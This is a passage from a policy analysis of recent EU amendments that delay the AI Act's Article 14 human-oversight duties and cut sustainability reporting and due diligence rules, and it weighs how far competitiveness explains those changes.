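The delay will matter even after the new date, because the duties don't automatically apply to systems already on the market. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before that date can keep selling the same model afterwards, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale without meeting Article 14, while one launched in January 2028 would have to comply. This gives providers a reason to launch early and then avoid redesigning a flawed system, though many will probably lose the exemption anyway because AI products change often. The 2024 Act also set a final compliance date of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which would limit the exemption for a city's complaints system if it counted as high-risk.

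Some of the other changes are permanent. Lawmakers narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so that AI its provider intends only to improve a product's convenience or performance usually falls outside it. They also moved AI in machinery from the AI Act to the machinery rules, under which the Commission must introduce a consistent level of protection by August 2028. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes this move to lobbying by the German chancellor, which would fit a concern for exporters, but a wiki is weak evidence of the negotiators' motives.

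Lawmakers tightened the Act in one respect, banning AI systems that produce images of child abuse or sexual images of real people without their consent. The National Law Review warns companies against reading the amendment as a broad pause in AI regulation. The ban shows that lawmakers would still add a duty during a push to reduce them, at least where the harm was obvious and easy to trace to a product.

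### How much competition explains

Competition explains a good deal of the change to the sustainability laws. The European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* states that the purpose of the final act is to simplify the rules "to boost EU competitiveness". The timing also supports this explanation. The new due diligence law didn't yet apply between May 2024 and February 2025, so nobody could have learned from experience what compliance cost. In those months, Draghi published his report and a new Commission took office with targets for cutting costs.

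Still, the EU would have had reasons to simplify its rules even without foreign rivals, because overlapping questionnaires would waste money anyway. The stated reasons for dropping the climate plan (paperwork and legal uncertainty) and the common liability rules (leaving more to national law) don't involve foreign competition either. But these are better reasons for clearer duties and a single set of forms than for exempting four in five companies. Fear of falling behind foreign rivals probably influenced the size of the cut more than the decision to simplify.

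Missing standards would justify some delay to Article 14 even if Europe had no competitors. The recitals mention competitiveness mainly where they discuss help for manufacturers that must follow both the AI Act and product safety law. The expected savings don't suggest a large competitive burden either. The European Commission estimates that the entire digital package, which also covers data and cybersecurity, would save €1.2 billion a year, and the AI changes account for only part of that.

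The length of the delay is harder to explain by standards alone. In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting the duties some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Lawmakers dropped the link to readiness and kept only the latest dates. If the standards are ready in early 2027, companies will still have until December. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, which is a good reason to prefer them regardless of foreign rivals, but these dates also give providers the longest delay the Commission had proposed.

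### What could restore the duties

The Commission must later assess whether the new scope of sustainability reporting is right, weighing investors' need for data against the effect on competitiveness. If it wants to extend the scope, it should consider simpler duties for the added companies. The Parliament and the national governments, which have just voted to exempt those companies, would have to approve any extension. Until then, the exempt companies can report voluntarily, though a company with a bad record has little reason to.

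Article 14 is in a stronger position because its duties will begin in December 2027 unless lawmakers change the date again, which they have shown they can do at short notice. If the standards are ready by then, lawmakers will need a different reason for another delay, and competition would be the obvious one to suspect.
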